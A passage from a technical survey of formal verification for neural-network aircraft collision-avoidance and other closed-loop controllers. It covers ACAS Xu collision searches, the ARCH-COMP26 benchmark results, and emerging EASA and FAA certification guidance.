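$$\dot x = v_x, \quad \dot y = v_y, \quad \dot v_x = -c\,v_y, \quad \dot v_y = c\,v_x.$$

Going back one second therefore means multiplying the state by a fixed matrix, which star sets can do exactly.

A collision in the rounded system might not occur in the original one, so Bak and Tran replayed each candidate without rounding. If the original system avoided the collision, they used finer rounding and searched again. They usually found a collision in the original system in less than a minute.

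In one tail chase, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. A system can reduce the number of collisions in simulations and still cause some that would not have happened without it. In another encounter, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. When the advisory switched, the direction to the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle jumps from $-\pi$ to $\pi$. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the error.

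The networks satisfy properties 3 and 4 everywhere in their original scope, but these collisions still occurred. The favourable assumptions strengthen the finding because they rule out sensor noise and a slow pilot as explanations.

Bak and Tran proved safety when the ownship flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and involved 3.7 million cases. It applies to the rounded system and checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second could cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone between checks. They write that enlarging the sets could extend the method to the time between checks. They also suggest that a system with built-in rounding could be attractive for certification, because it behaves like a large lookup table.

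Random simulation found far fewer kinds of collision than the backward search. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters, the number used in the earlier assessment of the system. A batch contained 17 collisions on average when the aircraft started at the same altitude, but 0.07 when they started at different altitudes, so a single batch of the second kind would probably have found none. In the collisions from different altitudes, the ownship flew at no more than 343 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 964.

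### From one varying quantity to all of them

Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed eight benchmarks of increasing scope, T1 to T8, in *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*. The aircraft start just outside the system's range, and the intruder flies straight. Sheikhi and Bak ran a million random simulations for each benchmark, once with both aircraft at the same altitude and once with more than 25 seconds until loss of vertical separation.

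| Benchmark | What varies | Collisions per million, same altitude | Collisions per million, different altitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Intruder position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | Intruder heading | 2,258 | 0 |
| T4 | Intruder position and heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | Intruder position and speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | Both speeds, intruder heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | Intruder position, both speeds | 4 | 0 |
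| T8 | All of these | 8 | 0 |

Sheikhi and Bak label their rates as percentages in the column headings but as collisions per million runs in the captions. The rates must be percentages, since 0.0022 collisions per million runs, for example, would mean less than one collision. Read as a percentage, the rate for T8 is also close to Bak and Tran's 17 collisions in 1.5 million runs.

The rates depend on the values chosen for the fixed quantities, so the higher rates for T1 to T5 don't mean that those cases are generally more dangerous. If the intruder turns constantly instead of flying straight, the T8 rate rises from 8 to between 411 and 599 per million, depending on the turn. Sheikhi and Bak also propose versions with sensor noise, delayed manoeuvres and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter.

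They believe that full verification of T8 is beyond current tools. At the same altitude, however, the simulations already violate all eight requirements, so no tool could prove them. A more useful task for verifiers would be to map which speeds and directions are safe, as Bak and Tran began to do for fast ownships.

### Other controlled systems in 2026

ARCH-COMP is a yearly friendly competition for tools that verify systems with continuous motion. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results for systems controlled by neural networks. The four participating tools were CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. CROWN-Reach extends α,β-CROWN, the VNN-COMP winner, to closed-loop problems. The organisers do not rank the tools, and not every tool attempted every benchmark.

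| Benchmark | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | Keep a safe distance from a braking car | All four tools proved it |
| VerticalCAS | Stay more than 100 feet above or below an intruder | Holds in 3 of 8 cases, violated in 5 |
| Navigation | Avoid an obstacle and reach a goal | Holds for both controllers |
| Spacecraft docking | Obey a speed limit that gets lower as the two spacecraft get closer | No tool reached a verdict |
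| CartPole | Balance a pole on a cart | CORA proved it for a smaller initial set |
| Quadrotor | Reach an altitude and stay there | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved it |
| Airplane | Stay within limits on position and angles | Violated |
| Attitude control | Avoid an unsafe set of rotations | Three tools proved it; immrax's result is unclear |
| Single pendulum | Stay within a range of angles | Three tools proved it; immrax reported a violation |
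| Double pendulum | Stay within limits on angles and speeds | Holds for one controller, violated for the other |
| TORA | Keep a moving cart within limits or bring it to a target | Holds for all three controllers |
| Unicycle | Drive a simple vehicle to a target | Holds |

The first three benchmarks concern collision or separation. In adaptive cruise control, the car ahead suddenly slows down, and for five seconds the controlled car must keep a distance of 10 plus 1.4 times its speed. The tools took between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds to prove this.

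VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, uses nine small networks with three inputs each to advise pilots to climb or descend. The requirement covers every acceleration a pilot might choose, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle value. The benchmark also starts 25 seconds before the aircraft lose horizontal separation and checks only the first ten seconds. A proof therefore doesn't cover the moment when they lose separation, and a violation means that they come within 100 feet vertically at least 15 seconds before that moment.

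The navigation benchmark compares two controllers for the same robot. One was trained in the ordinary way, on single points, and the other on sets of states. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. The training method can therefore make a closed-loop proof much easier.

Growing errors explain at least one of the unsolved cases. The docking spacecraft looked stable in CORA's simulations, but the set CORA computed grew too large to prove anything. Sasaki and colleagues say docking is difficult because of its nonlinear speed limit, and CartPole because of its frequent control steps. The CartPole controller acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in ten seconds. CORA's proof for CartPole shrinks each of the four initial ranges to 40% of its width, leaving less than 3% of the original set.

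Tools can also solve different versions of the same problem. Most assume that the controller updates at fixed intervals, but immrax assumes that it reacts continuously. On the single pendulum, a requirement that holds with fixed-interval updates fails with continuous control. For attitude control, immrax's results table reports a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

The 12 benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the verdicts hardly changed. Each controller has at most a thousand neurons, far fewer than many networks in VNN-COMP. Closed-loop benchmarks lack a standard format like VNN-LIB, so participants still read the requirements from a plain text file.

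### Tree ensembles in a closed loop

All 12 ARCH-COMP benchmarks use neural networks, and Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani checked their ACAS Xu ensembles only one decision at a time. The Beluga and Turtlebot tasks from the section on other requirements do test whether tree-ensemble policies remain safe over time, but they concern logistics and a simple robot.

Researchers could use Bak and Tran's method to build an aircraft benchmark for tree ensembles. The method only has to run the controller, and Bak and Tran expect it may work for other kinds of machine learning model. Researchers could replace the 45 networks with tree ensembles, keep the same aircraft model and rounding, and compare the collisions each controller allows.

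### What aviation authorities ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Collins Aerospace, which also proposed the remaining-life benchmark, to study how formal verification could support certification. *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance* (ForMuLA), published in April 2023, concludes that formal methods can help show that a model is stable and robust and behaves as intended. These are among EASA's certification objectives for machine learning.

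Their demonstration used an estimator of the remaining life of bearings. Its output guides maintenance on the ground, so an error is less immediately dangerous than one in collision avoidance. They do not recommend particular tools, and they call for more work on verifying large models. According to EASA, another research project, MLEAP, chose ACAS Xu as one of three test cases.

In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they cover systems that assist or collaborate with people. They may not cover a collision avoidance system that manoeuvres without a pilot. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to specific areas of aviation.

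EASA's objectives alone do not specify which proofs a developer should supply. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that no regulatory guidelines yet cover the tools and methods for meeting them. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are preparing joint guidance, known as ED-324 or ARP6983, on developing aircraft systems with machine learning. In August 2025, they were aiming to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

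The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored a report by Paul, Prince and colleagues on a broader way to argue that a learned system is safe, using an AI system for runway alignment as the example. The report does not set FAA policy. NASA (2024) lists formal checks of properties among the evidence for learned aircraft components, but does not specify how much evidence is enough.
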